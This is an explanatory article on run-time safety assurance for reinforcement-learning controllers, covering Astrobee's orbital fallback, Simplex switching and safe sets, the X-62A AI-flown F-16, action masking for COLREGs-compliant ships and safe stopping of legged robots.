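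The policy could not have learned to avoid obstacles, because the simulated space contained only the robot and the reward had no term for collisions. Someone had to choose goals with a clear path, and something other than the policy had to detect if the robot strayed from that path.

### From the simulator to the granite table

The team next tested the policy in NASA's Astrobee simulator, which runs the same control software as the robot. The policy reached its goals but was less accurate than the baseline controller. In a simulated 0.5 m undocking move, it slightly overshot, drifted further sideways than the baseline and turned noticeably, while the baseline had little orientation error.

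The next test used a real Astrobee at NASA's Ames Research Center. The robot floated on air bearings over a granite table two metres square, free to slide in two directions and turn about one axis. In one run the policy moved it 0.3 m forwards, again with some sideways drift and rotation, but within the limits for success. The policy also completed manoeuvres with Astrobee's arm attached as extra mass. These tests confirmed that the policy ran on the robot's computer and could drive real fans, but they could not cover vertical movement, pitch or roll, which the robot can perform only in weightlessness.

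### Seven minutes in orbit

The team had about seven minutes on the station. The robot undocked by moving 0.5 m, turned 20° one way and 20° the other, moved another 0.5 m along one axis, and flew to a point in front of its dock. It then tried to dock, failed, returned to the point and docked at the second attempt. Chapin and colleagues count these as eight manoeuvres.

During the first docking attempt, Astrobee's position error exceeded a threshold set for the RL policy. The robot's software detected this and automatically switched to the baseline controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started the second attempt, which succeeded even though the communications link had dropped out. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure, but they suspect a localisation problem related to the station's movement.

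In the laboratory's press release, *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space*, Winget (2025) writes that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt" within a five-minute window. By contrast, the paper reports a failed docking. Its account is more useful for safety because it records a fallback working on a real robot during an unplanned fault.

There was only one hand-over, and one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a mechanism that fails 19 times in 20. The cause of the hand-over is also unknown, which matters because the baseline controller relies on the same localisation as the policy did. If the position estimate was drifting, a controller that held the robot still relative to that estimate would have drifted with it. If the policy itself was at fault, the baseline was a sound replacement. A policy fault is also plausible, because at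 the 8% failure rate measured in simulation, about half of all runs of eight manoeuvres would include at least one failure, although the goals in orbit were probably easier than the randomised ones.

The policy also tracked less accurately in orbit than the baseline does in simulation, though it stayed within the limits for success. It had overshot the 0.5 m undocking target in NASA's simulator but stopped short of it in orbit. Chapin and colleagues present the flight as a proof of concept and leave verifiable safety guarantees to later work.

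### The Simplex architecture

Such guarantees can come from outside the policy. In run-time assurance, engineers leave the complicated controller unverified and verify a simpler mechanism that can override it. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which switches to a different controller, whereas a safety filter corrects individual actions. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), researchers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it runs. Others later applied it to deep learning.

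At each time step, the system does the following:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state the robot would be in after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe from that state.
4. If it could, the action goes to the motors. Otherwise the switch sends the backup controller's action instead.

The third step depends on a distinction that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) draws between two sets of states. The constraint set contains the states that break no safety rule at this moment. The safe set is the smaller group from which the backup controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 mph is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no driver could stop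 it in time.

The guarantee then follows by induction. Suppose the robot starts in the safe set. The monitor accepts the policy's action only if it has checked that the next state is also in the set. Otherwise the backup acts, and by definition it keeps the robot in the set. The same holds at every later step, so the robot never leaves. The argument does not depend on how the policy works, so the guarantee holds even if the policy is stochastic, badly trained or recently replaced.

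The argument does need a correct estimate of the robot's state, a model that predicts its movement well enough, and a backup that performs as the model assumes. These can fail. In one of Stewart and colleagues' simulations, NASA's baseline controller moved Astrobee smoothly at its normal mass but oscillated when the robot was 7 kg lighter, so a safe set calculated for one mass may be wrong for another.

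### Why the switch must come early

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the safe set with a spacecraft that moves along a line towards an obstacle. The same calculation works for a robot approaching a docking panel. If d is the distance left, v the approach speed and a the strongest braking the fans can provide, the robot needs v²/2a to stop. The backup can prevent a collision only while

v² ≤ 2ad

Take an illustrative braking rate of 0.05 m/s² and an approach at 0.2 m/s. The robot needs 0.4 m to stop. The result depends on how far away it is when the backup starts to brake:

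| Distance when braking starts | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Stops 0.1 m from the panel |
| 0.4 m | Stops just at the panel |
| 0.3 m | Hits the panel at 0.10 m/s |
| 0.1 m | Hits the panel at 0.17 m/s |

The switching threshold has to depend on speed as well as distance. A rule based on distance alone, such as "switch when the robot is within 0.1 m", would look cautious but hardly reduce the impact.

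Checking only the present state is not enough either. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m away at 0.2 m/s, which satisfies the inequality, and the next check comes half a second later. If the policy commands full thrust towards the panel, the robot will then be 0.39 m away at 0.225 m/s and will need 0.51 m to stop. Even with the backup braking as hard as it can, the robot will hit the panel at about 0.11 m/s. A monitor that predicts the state one step ahead rejects the thrust command before it takes effect. To allow for the worst command the policy could give at this speed, the monitor has to switch to the backup at 0.61 m instead of 0.4 m.

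The monitor also needs a margin for errors in its information. If the position estimate can be wrong by 0.1 m, the switching distance becomes 0.71 m. An added payload increases this distance further.

A real docking ends in contact, so engineers would set a permitted contact speed, v꜀, rather than always requiring the robot to stop short of the panel. The condition then becomes v² ≤ v꜀² + 2ad. Chapin and colleagues report that their monitor used a threshold on position error, but they don't give its value or say whether they derived it from a braking calculation like this one. The baseline held the robot safely from the state it was in, but that doesn't show it could have done so from every state the threshold allowed.

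### Finding the safe set

The safe set is a simple formula for motion in one direction, but it may be too hard to calculate in advance for a robot that moves and turns in three dimensions among walls. Engineers can instead certify a small region in advance and have the monitor simulate the backup while the robot runs. At each step, the monitor predicts what would happen if the backup took over now. It accepts the policy's action only if the predicted path breaks no rule and ends in the certified region. For Astrobee, that region could be a set of resting positions clear of the walls. Prediction errors grow as the path gets longer.

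*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this method can use run-time checks instead of verifying the backup controller in advance. The backup proposes a recovery path, and the monitor accepts the policy's action only if that path passes the checks. When the backup fails to find a new path, the robot follows the last one that passed. In one of the paper's simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

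A small certified region makes the robot overly cautious, because the monitor rejects actions from which the backup could have recovered. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by preparing several backup controllers and constructing the region at run time to suit the circumstances. The system can also switch between backups during a recovery. In the paper's tests, the robot remained safe when the researchers injected faults, and the system protected a controller trained by imitation.

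### Handing control back, and false alarms

The designer also has to decide when the policy gets control back. If it does so as soon as the robot re-enters the safe set, the policy may steer the robot straight out again, and the robot jerks as control switches back and forth. A latched design leaves the backup in charge until a separate condition is met. Astrobee's design was in effect latched, since the baseline held the robot until an operator started the next attempt. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional scheme. They add rules for switching back and retrain the policy after it has triggered a switch. Retraining does not affect the safety proof because the proof does not rely on the policy.

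Switching too early also has drawbacks. The longest experience with this kind of switching comes from Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of an F-16 from the pilot, who is the unverified controller in this case, when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

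Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

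If Auto GCAS's inertial navigation failed without warning, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so a separate failure monitor disables the automatic recovery when a supporting sensor is faulty. An equivalent monitor for Astrobee would compare the position estimate with an independent measurement before the baseline relied on it.

### Watching the robot or watching for the unfamiliar

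A monitor of physical limits reacts to what the robot does, whatever the cause. For example, it would switch to the trusted controller if the robot moved too fast because of a bad policy, a failed fan or a software error. But the limit has to be defined in measurable terms, and the monitor doesn't react until the robot gets close to it.

Another kind of monitor estimates when the policy's decisions are likely to be unreliable. Some methods train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Others measure how far the current input differs from the training data. In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues tried the second approach on a simulated warehouse vehicle that steers by camera. They trained a second network to compress images of the warehouse and reconstruct them. It reproduced familiar obstacles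 well but blurred obstacles of a new colour and shape. The monitor turned this difference in quality into an uncertainty score, and a high score could trigger a safe policy as simple as stopping to wait for help.

The vehicle then drove about 70 runs among the new obstacles. Some of the runs that ended in a crash had high scores, but very few of the runs without a crash did, so false alarms were rare. Other crashes had low scores. A network can make mistakes even in situations it has often seen, so the vehicle may have hit a familiar wall, for example, with nothing unfamiliar to detect.

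The researchers also calculated the scores for the last state of each run, after the run had ended. This shows that the score is related to crashes, but not that it would rise soon enough to prevent one. The illustrative warehouse robot needs 1.58 m to stop, so an alarm half a metre from the obstacle would be too late. An uncertainty score has no built-in connection to stopping distance, so it cannot replace the safe set.

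On Astrobee, an uncertainty monitor might have missed the suspected fault, because the policy received only errors and velocities, and a slowly drifting position estimate would have produced normal-looking values. Like an AI camera in a warehouse, the monitor could still be useful as an extra trigger, as long as a low uncertainty score can't override a physical limit.

### What the aviation standard requires

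Aviation has a published standard for this architecture, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. Its authors had uncrewed aircraft in mind. It calls the untrusted part the "complex function", which may be a learned policy or any other component without conventional aerospace assurance, and surrounds it with four components that do need assurance:

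- an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency before the other components use them;
- a safety monitor, which compares the behaviour of the aircraft or the complex function with a trigger threshold;
- a switch, which passes on the output that the monitor has selected;
- one or more recovery functions, which keep the aircraft in a safe state.

The designer must define the aircraft's safety bounds and derive the trigger threshold from them. Crossing the threshold is normal and leads to a recovery, but crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. In the docking example, the bound would be the maximum permitted contact speed, and the threshold would be the combination of speed and distance before contact at which the backup has to act.

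F3269 also allows a designer to claim protection only for conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If Astrobee's monitor worked throughout the station but its baseline controller could recover only at low speed, the designer could claim protection only at low speed.

Under F3269, a safety assessment of the particular aircraft determines how rigorously the developer must assure each of the four components. The standard sets no single failure rate for them. The developer derives requirements from the standard, writes them into the aircraft's specification and verifies them there. Meeting the standard doesn't by itself certify the aircraft. According to ASTM, one benefit is that developers can update the complex function after certification with less repeated approval work.

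F3269 did not apply to APIARY, which was a research flight inside a spacecraft. APIARY still had the monitor, switch and recovery function that the standard describes, and all three worked once. Their shared input was the weak point, because a localisation fault could have affected all three together.

### The X-62A: a pilot as the backup

F3269 allows a human to act as the recovery function. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took this approach with the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that machine-learning agents could fly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents learned from rewards over billions of simulated manoeuvres. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added structural limits before the agents flew the real aircraft.

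The first flights took place in December 2022. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) describes several flights against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot aboard. The team met no major problems but found differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes a build-up from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet (about 610 m) at 1,200 mph. The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

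The official total is 21 test flights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* dates them from December 2022 to September 2023, which includes the month of the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead places all 21 before the dogfight phase. The Air Force has not published the number of engagements, and the programme manager declined to say who won.

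The record is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a low failure rate. Even if one unchanged system had flown all 21 flights without a disengagement, it could still need intervention on 13% of flights. In fact, more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed over the programme, so the early flights are better evidence about the build-up and the test team's methods than about the agent that flew in September. The Pentagon's update, quoted by DefenseScoop, describes the work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods" for such systems.

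The dogfights also did not test the fallback, since the pilots never used it. If 1,200 mph was the aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would have had to notice a wrong turn, judge it and take over within that time. The staged build-up therefore mattered because it let the team find bad behaviour at distances where a pilot could still intervene.

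In May 2024 the X-62A carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 mph while it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). On eight later flights, AI agents made 27 intercepts using an infrared sensor (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). These included runs against a live T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The sensor makes the tests more realistic, but it is also another input that can fail, so the safety argument has to account for it.

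In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the standard fleet, fitted with a conversion kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot on board can change between human and AI control with one switch. The work is meant to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft, which will have no pilot on board to take over. Their recovery function will have to be automatic or depend on a radio link, and the safety pilots' record in the F-16 will not be evidence that either kind works.

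## Ships: checking each action before it is taken

Software on a ship can check the available actions in advance and let the policy choose only among those that pass, whereas Astrobee's backup controller took over after the robot had strayed. Ships suit this approach because they move slowly. A large vessel may hold a turn for 40 seconds, which leaves time for a long calculation. Ships also share one written set of traffic rules, the international collision regulations of 1972 (COLREGs), so the software can check whether an action is lawful as well as whether it would cause a collision.

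Much of this work comes from the Technical University of Munich. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) sorts safe RL methods by how strongly they ensure safety. Soft constraints, such as a penalty in the reward, make unsafe behaviour less likely. Probabilistic guarantees, which can come from probabilistic model checking, limit the remaining risk. Hard guarantees rule out violations if certain assumptions hold. The term "provably safe RL" refers to methods that give hard guarantees during both training and operation.

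The Munich researchers verify actions online, checking only the situation the ship is in. Engineers could in principle verify a finished policy for every situation before the ship sails, but traffic produces too many situations, and every retraining would require a new proof.

### Writing a traffic rule as a formula

When two power-driven vessels are on crossing courses, the one that sees the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. The other must keep its course and speed ("stand on"). Human officers apply this rule with judgement. According to the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, so programmers have to supply one.

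Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With their values filled in, the formula is:

G( persistent_crossing ⟹ F[0, 130 s] maneuver_crossing ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] ¬collision_possible )

G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment in this interval", and ¬ means "not". Whenever a lasting crossing encounter begins, the ship must make a proper turn within 130 seconds, and at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds it must no longer be on a collision course.

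The names in the formula are predicates, which a computer evaluates as true or false from measured positions, headings and speeds:

- *collision_possible* is true if the ships, on their present headings, would pass too close within the next 420 seconds. "Too close" means entering a circle around the other ship with a radius of three times its length.
- *persistent_crossing* is true if a collision is possible, the other ship lies between 5° and 112.5° to starboard and points across the bow, and this situation will last at least 60 seconds.
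- *maneuver_crossing* is true once the ship has turned at least 20° to starboard, enough for the other crew to notice.

The numbers used to express a traffic rule as a formula can change a ship's legal duty. Krasowski and Althoff treat an encounter as head-on if the other vessel is within 5° of straight ahead, whereas *Staying on Spec* (2026), a study of monitoring ships in operation, uses 10°. If a vessel approaches from 7° to port, the ship may therefore have to hold its course under the 5° definition, because the encounter is a crossing, but turn to starboard under the 10° definition, because it is head-on. Even with a proof that the ship obeys the formula, a maritime lawyer still has to judge whether the formula expresses the rule.

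### Every position the other ship could reach

Reachability analysis calculates all the positions a vessel could reach, rather than only the most likely one. Krasowski and Althoff model the other ship as a point that can accelerate in any direction at up to 0.045 m/s² and never exceeds 10 m/s. After t seconds, it can be at most ½ × 0.045 × t² metres from where a steady course would have taken it. This distance is 81 m after one minute, 324 m after two and 729 m after three. The software then enlarges the area of possible positions to allow for the size of the hull.

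If the autonomous ship's current course would take it into this region within the next 180 seconds, the software declares an emergency and hands control to a separate emergency controller. Otherwise, the ships can't collide in that time as long as the autonomous ship holds its course and the other ship stays within the assumed limits.

The give-way check, used for ordinary crossings, considers a narrower range of movements by the other ship. It assumes that the other ship will keep its course and speed, as the COLREGs require, and adds a margin around that ship's hull. If it allowed for everything the other ship could do over several minutes, it would reject many sensible turns. The check therefore relies on the other crew obeying the rules, and the emergency check is there in case they do not.

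### From 49 actions to two

Suppose a policy is steering a 175 m container ship north at 6 m/s, and a ship of the same length is approaching from the east at 5 m/s. The first is 2,400 m from the point where their paths cross and the second is 2,000 m from it, so both will arrive in 400 seconds. (The positions and speeds are illustrative, but the settings of the check are Krasowski and Althoff's.)

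The policy normally has 49 actions, each pairing one of seven accelerations with one of seven turning rates. The crossing rule excludes turning to port or going straight. Of the three starboard turning rates, the slowest turns the ship 14° in a 40-second segment, short of the required 20°. The other two turn it 28° and 41°.

The software simulates both turns and checks that the ships stay apart during them. It then projects the new courses forward. After the 28° turn the ships would pass about 800 m apart, and after the 41° turn about 1,170 m apart. Both exceed the required 525 m, so the software adds both turns to the permitted set and the policy chooses between them.

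A single turn is not always enough. If the container ship were moving at 3 m/s and the other at 7 m/s, again 400 seconds from a collision, the 28° turn would leave only about 280 m between them. The software would then search for a longer manoeuvre, either repeating the turn or following it with a stretch at steady or increasing speed. The manoeuvre can have up to five segments, lasting 200 seconds in total. The software permits the first turn only if at least one continuation ends clear of the other ship, and it then restricts the policy to such continuations.

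### Masking, replacement and projection

Shielding places a check between a policy and the machine so that only approved actions take effect. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) writes the check as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if action a passes in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never pass an unsafe one.

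The idea of checking each action before it is taken has been traced to 2018 work by Alshiekh and others. Their policy ranked several actions, and a "shield" carried out the highest-ranked one that passed its check, or a random safe action if none did. The shield built its check from temporal-logic formulas, but the calculation grew exponentially with the number of states, so the method suited only small, grid-like worlds.

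Action masking removes the rejected actions before the policy chooses, and this is the method Krasowski and Althoff use. The remaining probabilities are scaled up so that they add to one:

π_masked(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, b) π(b | s)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose the unmasked policy gives the 28° turn a probability of 10%, the 41° turn 5%, and everything else 85%. Masking raises the two turns to 67% and 33%. A stochastic policy can still vary its choice, but only between permitted actions.

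With action replacement, the policy can select any action, and the software substitutes a safe one if the selected action fails the safety check. The substitute may be a random permitted action or a fixed fail-safe one. Because the software needs only one safe action, replacement can be much faster than checking every action.

Action projection looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

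minimise distance(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1

If the policy proposes a 10° starboard turn and the check permits only turns of 20° or more, projection changes the turn to 20°, the nearest permitted value. Engineers often define the permitted actions with control barrier functions or by predicting the vessel's path. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) describes a filter that uses path prediction and makes the smallest change to the policy's command that keeps the vessel safe over a prediction horizon.

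These methods affect learning differently. Masking lets the policy explore within the permitted set. Projection moves many different proposals to the edge of the set, so the policy gains most of its experience there. Replacement with random safe actions spreads the experience more evenly. But projection and replacement both carry out actions the policy did not choose, which can disturb algorithms such as PPO that are designed to learn from the policy's own choices. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a related problem by making the correction differentiable, so that training can calculate how a change in the proposal would change the corrected action.

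Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five RL algorithms with ten training runs each. All three methods kept the machines safe. On the drone, replacement gave the highest average reward. Adding a penalty each time the check intervened raised the reward further, above that of the unprotected policies. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimiser with no solution. The comparison doesn't settle which method is best for ships, partly because it used a simple first version of masking for continuous actions. Masking is much easier with a fixed list of turns.

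### What the check costs

Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 dangerous two-ship encounters in simulation and kept 30% of them for testing. They compared a basic policy, a policy with an added reward for following the COLREGs, and a policy that also had the check throughout training. They trained each type ten times. They also tested the first two policies with the check switched on only after training.

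| Policy | Check active | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per run | Time steps in emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Never | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule reward | Never | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Basic | Test only | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule reward | Test only | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Rule reward | Training and test | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |

Rewarding policies for obeying the rules barely reduced violations, while the check eliminated them. The check's result was expected from the proof, since the researchers scored violations with the same formalised rules that the check enforces. The collision result is more informative. The ten policies of each type made 6,000 test runs in total, and the unchecked policies collided in roughly 180 of them.

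The policy trained with the check reached its goal slightly less often than the rule-reward policy, and its runs lasted 19% longer. Adding the check only after training nearly halved the success rate. Krasowski and Althoff suggest this happened because the check led the policies into situations they had rarely met in training. A developer who plans to use the check should therefore train with it from the start.

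The researchers also tested the policies on 49 close encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the US coast. The unchecked policies collided in 0.41% of these runs, or about two in 490, and the checked policies never did. Even if the check made no difference, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no collisions in 490 runs, so these results are weak evidence of how many collisions it prevents. The recorded encounters were also easier for policies that had trained without the check. Switching it on lowered the rule-reward policy's success rate only from 84.7% to 82.4%.

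### Where the guarantee stops

Krasowski and Althoff prove that the ship follows their version of the traffic rules, but not that it never collides. The COLREGs require a last-minute manoeuvre when the other vessel fails to act, but do not specify which manoeuvre minimises the risk, so the researchers designed an emergency controller. Depending on the ships' positions, it steers behind the other ship, turns 90° or accelerates away. It prevented every collision in the tests, but there is no proof that it always will. It was in control for 6% of the time steps, which were the most dangerous ones.

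The proof also assumes open water, exactly two vessels, perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and speed, and an accurate model of the autonomous ship. In the model, the ship reaches its chosen turning rate at once, but a real hull takes time to start turning. If the turning rate built up with a time constant of 20 seconds (an illustrative value), the ship in the example would turn only about 16° in 40 seconds, not the 28° the software assumed when it approved the turn.

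The limits assumed for the other vessel can also be wrong. The assumed maximum speed of 10 m/s is about 19 knots, which some vessels exceed. A faster vessel could leave the region the software calculated, and the emergency check might then react too late.

With a third ship present, a vessel may have no permitted action, because the rules may require it to hold its course for one ship and turn for another. Krasowski and Althoff say that regulators would have to resolve such conflicts before anyone could write a complete check. Even with only two ships, they tune the settings by hand so that the software detects an encounter early enough for the vessel to finish its turn before an emergency begins. They have not proved that the settings always allow this, and leave the proof to future work.

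### Fallback plans and measured limits

One option is to keep a fallback plan ready, as Simplex designs do, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend this for projection too. However, it is hard to say where such a plan should end at sea. A car can often stop at the roadside. A ship moving at 6 m/s needs 125 seconds and 375 m to stop at 0.048 m/s², the strongest braking the policy may choose, and other vessels can still hit it once it has stopped.

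Another reply is to fit the limits to measured data. In conformance checking, engineers compare a model with recorded movements and widen its limits until the predicted region contains all of them. *Staying on Spec* uses data in a similar way to compute reachable sets for the other vessel. Wider limits make the model more trustworthy, but they also make the ship more cautious. For example, doubling the acceleration limit increases the region's radius after one minute from 81 m to 162 m. A vessel could still move in a way that no recorded vessel did. A monitor can help by comparing the model's predictions with the ships' recent movements and raising an alarm when they no longer match.

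Safety checks also need to account for sensor errors. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that enlarges the area a crewless vessel must avoid when its position estimates are less certain. In simulations with ten other ships, more than it encountered in training, the vessel succeeded in 82.0% of runs.

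A safety filter that works as designed can still fail because of an error it does not model. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), a predictive safety filter failed to prevent 3 collisions in 300 simulations based on real locations. In one environment, its safety margins also sometimes stopped the vessel from making progress even though a clear path existed. The paper proposes a more robust filter as the next step.

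### Trials at sea and training on hard cases

In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a masked policy on a real 17-ton crewless vessel, with an operator aboard who could take over. The policy, trained only in simulation, chose among 18 headings once a second while the vessel travelled at 10 knots. The coastline and fixed obstacles existed only on the vessel's chart, but the system also accounted for real ships that broadcast their positions. The vessel reached its goals without a collision in two scenarios. *Sim2Sea* shows the routes but doesn't give the number of runs or the number of real ships the vessel had to avoid.

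Their mask is a rule of thumb, with no proof that it prevents collisions. It rejects a heading if the vessel's projected straight-line path leads to a collision within a short time. The paper's example is five control steps, or about 26 m of travel at one step per second. In simulation, the mask roughly halved the training needed, and the full system succeeded in 93% of runs along a coast and 90% in a port. On the real vessel, the researchers also tested a version of the policy without a memory of recent movements, which steered erratically and collided despite the mask. They say the mask offers "only partial protection" because it ignores how the vessel really moves.

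*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) improves the policy's behaviour instead of restricting its actions. The software searches for movements of a second, law-abiding ship that lead the policy to break a rule, then adds these encounters to the policy's training. It guides the search by scoring each encounter by how close the policy came to a violation.

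These results also show that a compliance rate can overstate how well a policy follows the rules, because a ship that never meets another one cannot break the crossing rule and so counts as compliant. On 10,000 random encounters, the ordinary policy complied 95.7% of the time. In the encounters where a give-way rule actually applied, it complied only 78.3% of the time, compared with 89% to 90% for policies trained on the difficult cases. That training raised compliance on the difficult cases from 35.9% to between 72% and 73%, but on the random encounters it reduced the share of runs that reached the goal from 75.1% to about 45%. Training of this kind does not guarantee compliance, but it could be combined with a mask, which would then have to remove fewer of the policy's proposed actions.

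None of these results is an approval for commercial use. Classification societies set technical standards for ships and certify that ships meet them. One society, the American Bureau of Shipping, supported the research in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), but that support does not mean it accepts a proof as evidence of safety. Krasowski and Althoff do not report submitting their proof to a society. A surveyor assessing it would need sea trials showing that the ship turns as the model predicts, traffic data showing that other vessels stay within the assumed limits, and separate evidence for the emergency controller.

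## Legged robots: when a safe stop needs the learned controller

Cutting power to a wheeled warehouse robot applies its brakes, and the robot is safe once they hold it still. A robot that balances on legs needs power to stand, so if a safety device cuts the current, the robot falls, perhaps onto the person it should have avoided. Stopping such a robot safely requires keeping its balance controller running, and on many recent legged robots that controller is a neural network trained with RL.

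### What a power cut does

As an illustration, a rigid robot 1.3 m tall, about the height of a small humanoid, with its mass spread evenly from feet to head, would fall quickly from a 5° lean if nothing corrected it. The lean would reach about 14° after half a second, and the robot would hit the floor after 1.1 s, with its head moving at about 6 m/s, several times walking speed. A real robot's knees would also fold, which would change the path of the fall but wouldn't make it safe.

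Four-legged robots cope better with losing power. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, used this in training by dropping a simulated Unitree Go2-W, a 22 kg robot with a wheel at the end of each leg, from a height of 28 cm with no torque in its joints. It landed in various lying positions without toppling over. Cutting power halfway up a staircase would be much more dangerous.

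The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 halts the machine under power and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts the machine and leaves the power on. A category 0 stop makes a balancing robot fall. In a category 1 stop, the robot could halt and sit down before losing power, while in a category 2 stop it would halt and stay standing. Both depend on the balance controller working throughout the stop.

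The controller therefore joins the chain of parts whose failure rates designers add together. If a robot made one protective stop an hour and lost its balance in one stop out of 1,000, the chain would fail about once in 1,000 hours. That is 1,000 times the highest rate that PL d allows, however good the scanner and safety computer are. A backup controller like Astrobee's doesn't solve this problem, because a legged robot's backup has to balance too.

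### ETH Zurich's two learned layers

The best-documented early example of a city robot with this design comes from ETH Zurich. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged robot with powered wheels instead of feet. The robot rolls on flat ground and steps over kerbs and stairs, and it learned when to switch between the two.

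The robot uses two policies. Ten times a second, a navigation policy receives the next two waypoints, a map of the surrounding terrain heights and the robot's last 20 recorded positions, spaced half a metre apart. It outputs a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning speed. Fifty times a second, a locomotion policy turns these speeds into targets for the 12 leg joints and four wheels while keeping the robot upright.

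The team trained the locomotion policy first. A "teacher" network learned in simulation with information no real robot has, such as exact friction and contact forces. A "student" network then learned to imitate the teacher from noisy sensor data. The researchers froze the student and trained the navigation policy on top of it, so the navigation policy learned how this locomotion policy responds, including its delays and errors. The navigation policy also receives the locomotion network's internal memory as an input. If a developer replaced the locomotion policy, the old tests of the navigation policy would no longer apply.

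The navigation policy can't command more than 2.0 m/s forwards or 1.0 m/s backwards, but this doesn't limit the robot's actual speed, which differed from the command by 0.24 m/s on average in a simulated test course. Lee and colleagues also observed that the locomotion policy sometimes didn't follow a command that took the robot too close to an obstacle. That is useful when the command is wrong, but it shows that a speed command, including a command to stop, doesn't fully determine how the legs move.

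The locomotion policy learned to stand still in the same way as it learned everything else, through its reward. When the commanded speed is below 0.05 m/s, one term of the reward is

2 × exp(−2v²)

where v is the horizontal speed of the robot's body. The term is worth 2 at rest and 1.21 at 0.5 m/s, so the policy has a clear reason to slow down. At 0.1 m/s it is still worth 1.96, so a robot that creeps forward instead of stopping loses only 2% of this reward. Nothing in the formula sets a maximum stopping distance, and designers who need one have to measure it on the finished policy.

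### Kilometres through Zurich

Lee and colleagues tested the robot on mock delivery missions in Zurich and Seville. Their most detailed results come from Glattpark, a district of Zurich. They spent about 90 minutes scanning an area of 245 by 345 m with a handheld laser, and an expert marked out a network of routes that avoided private property and flower beds. The robot then drove to 13 goals over several missions, each longer than half an hour. It covered 8.3 km over stairs, grass, gravel and pavements shared with pedestrians, and averaged 1.68 m/s while moving.

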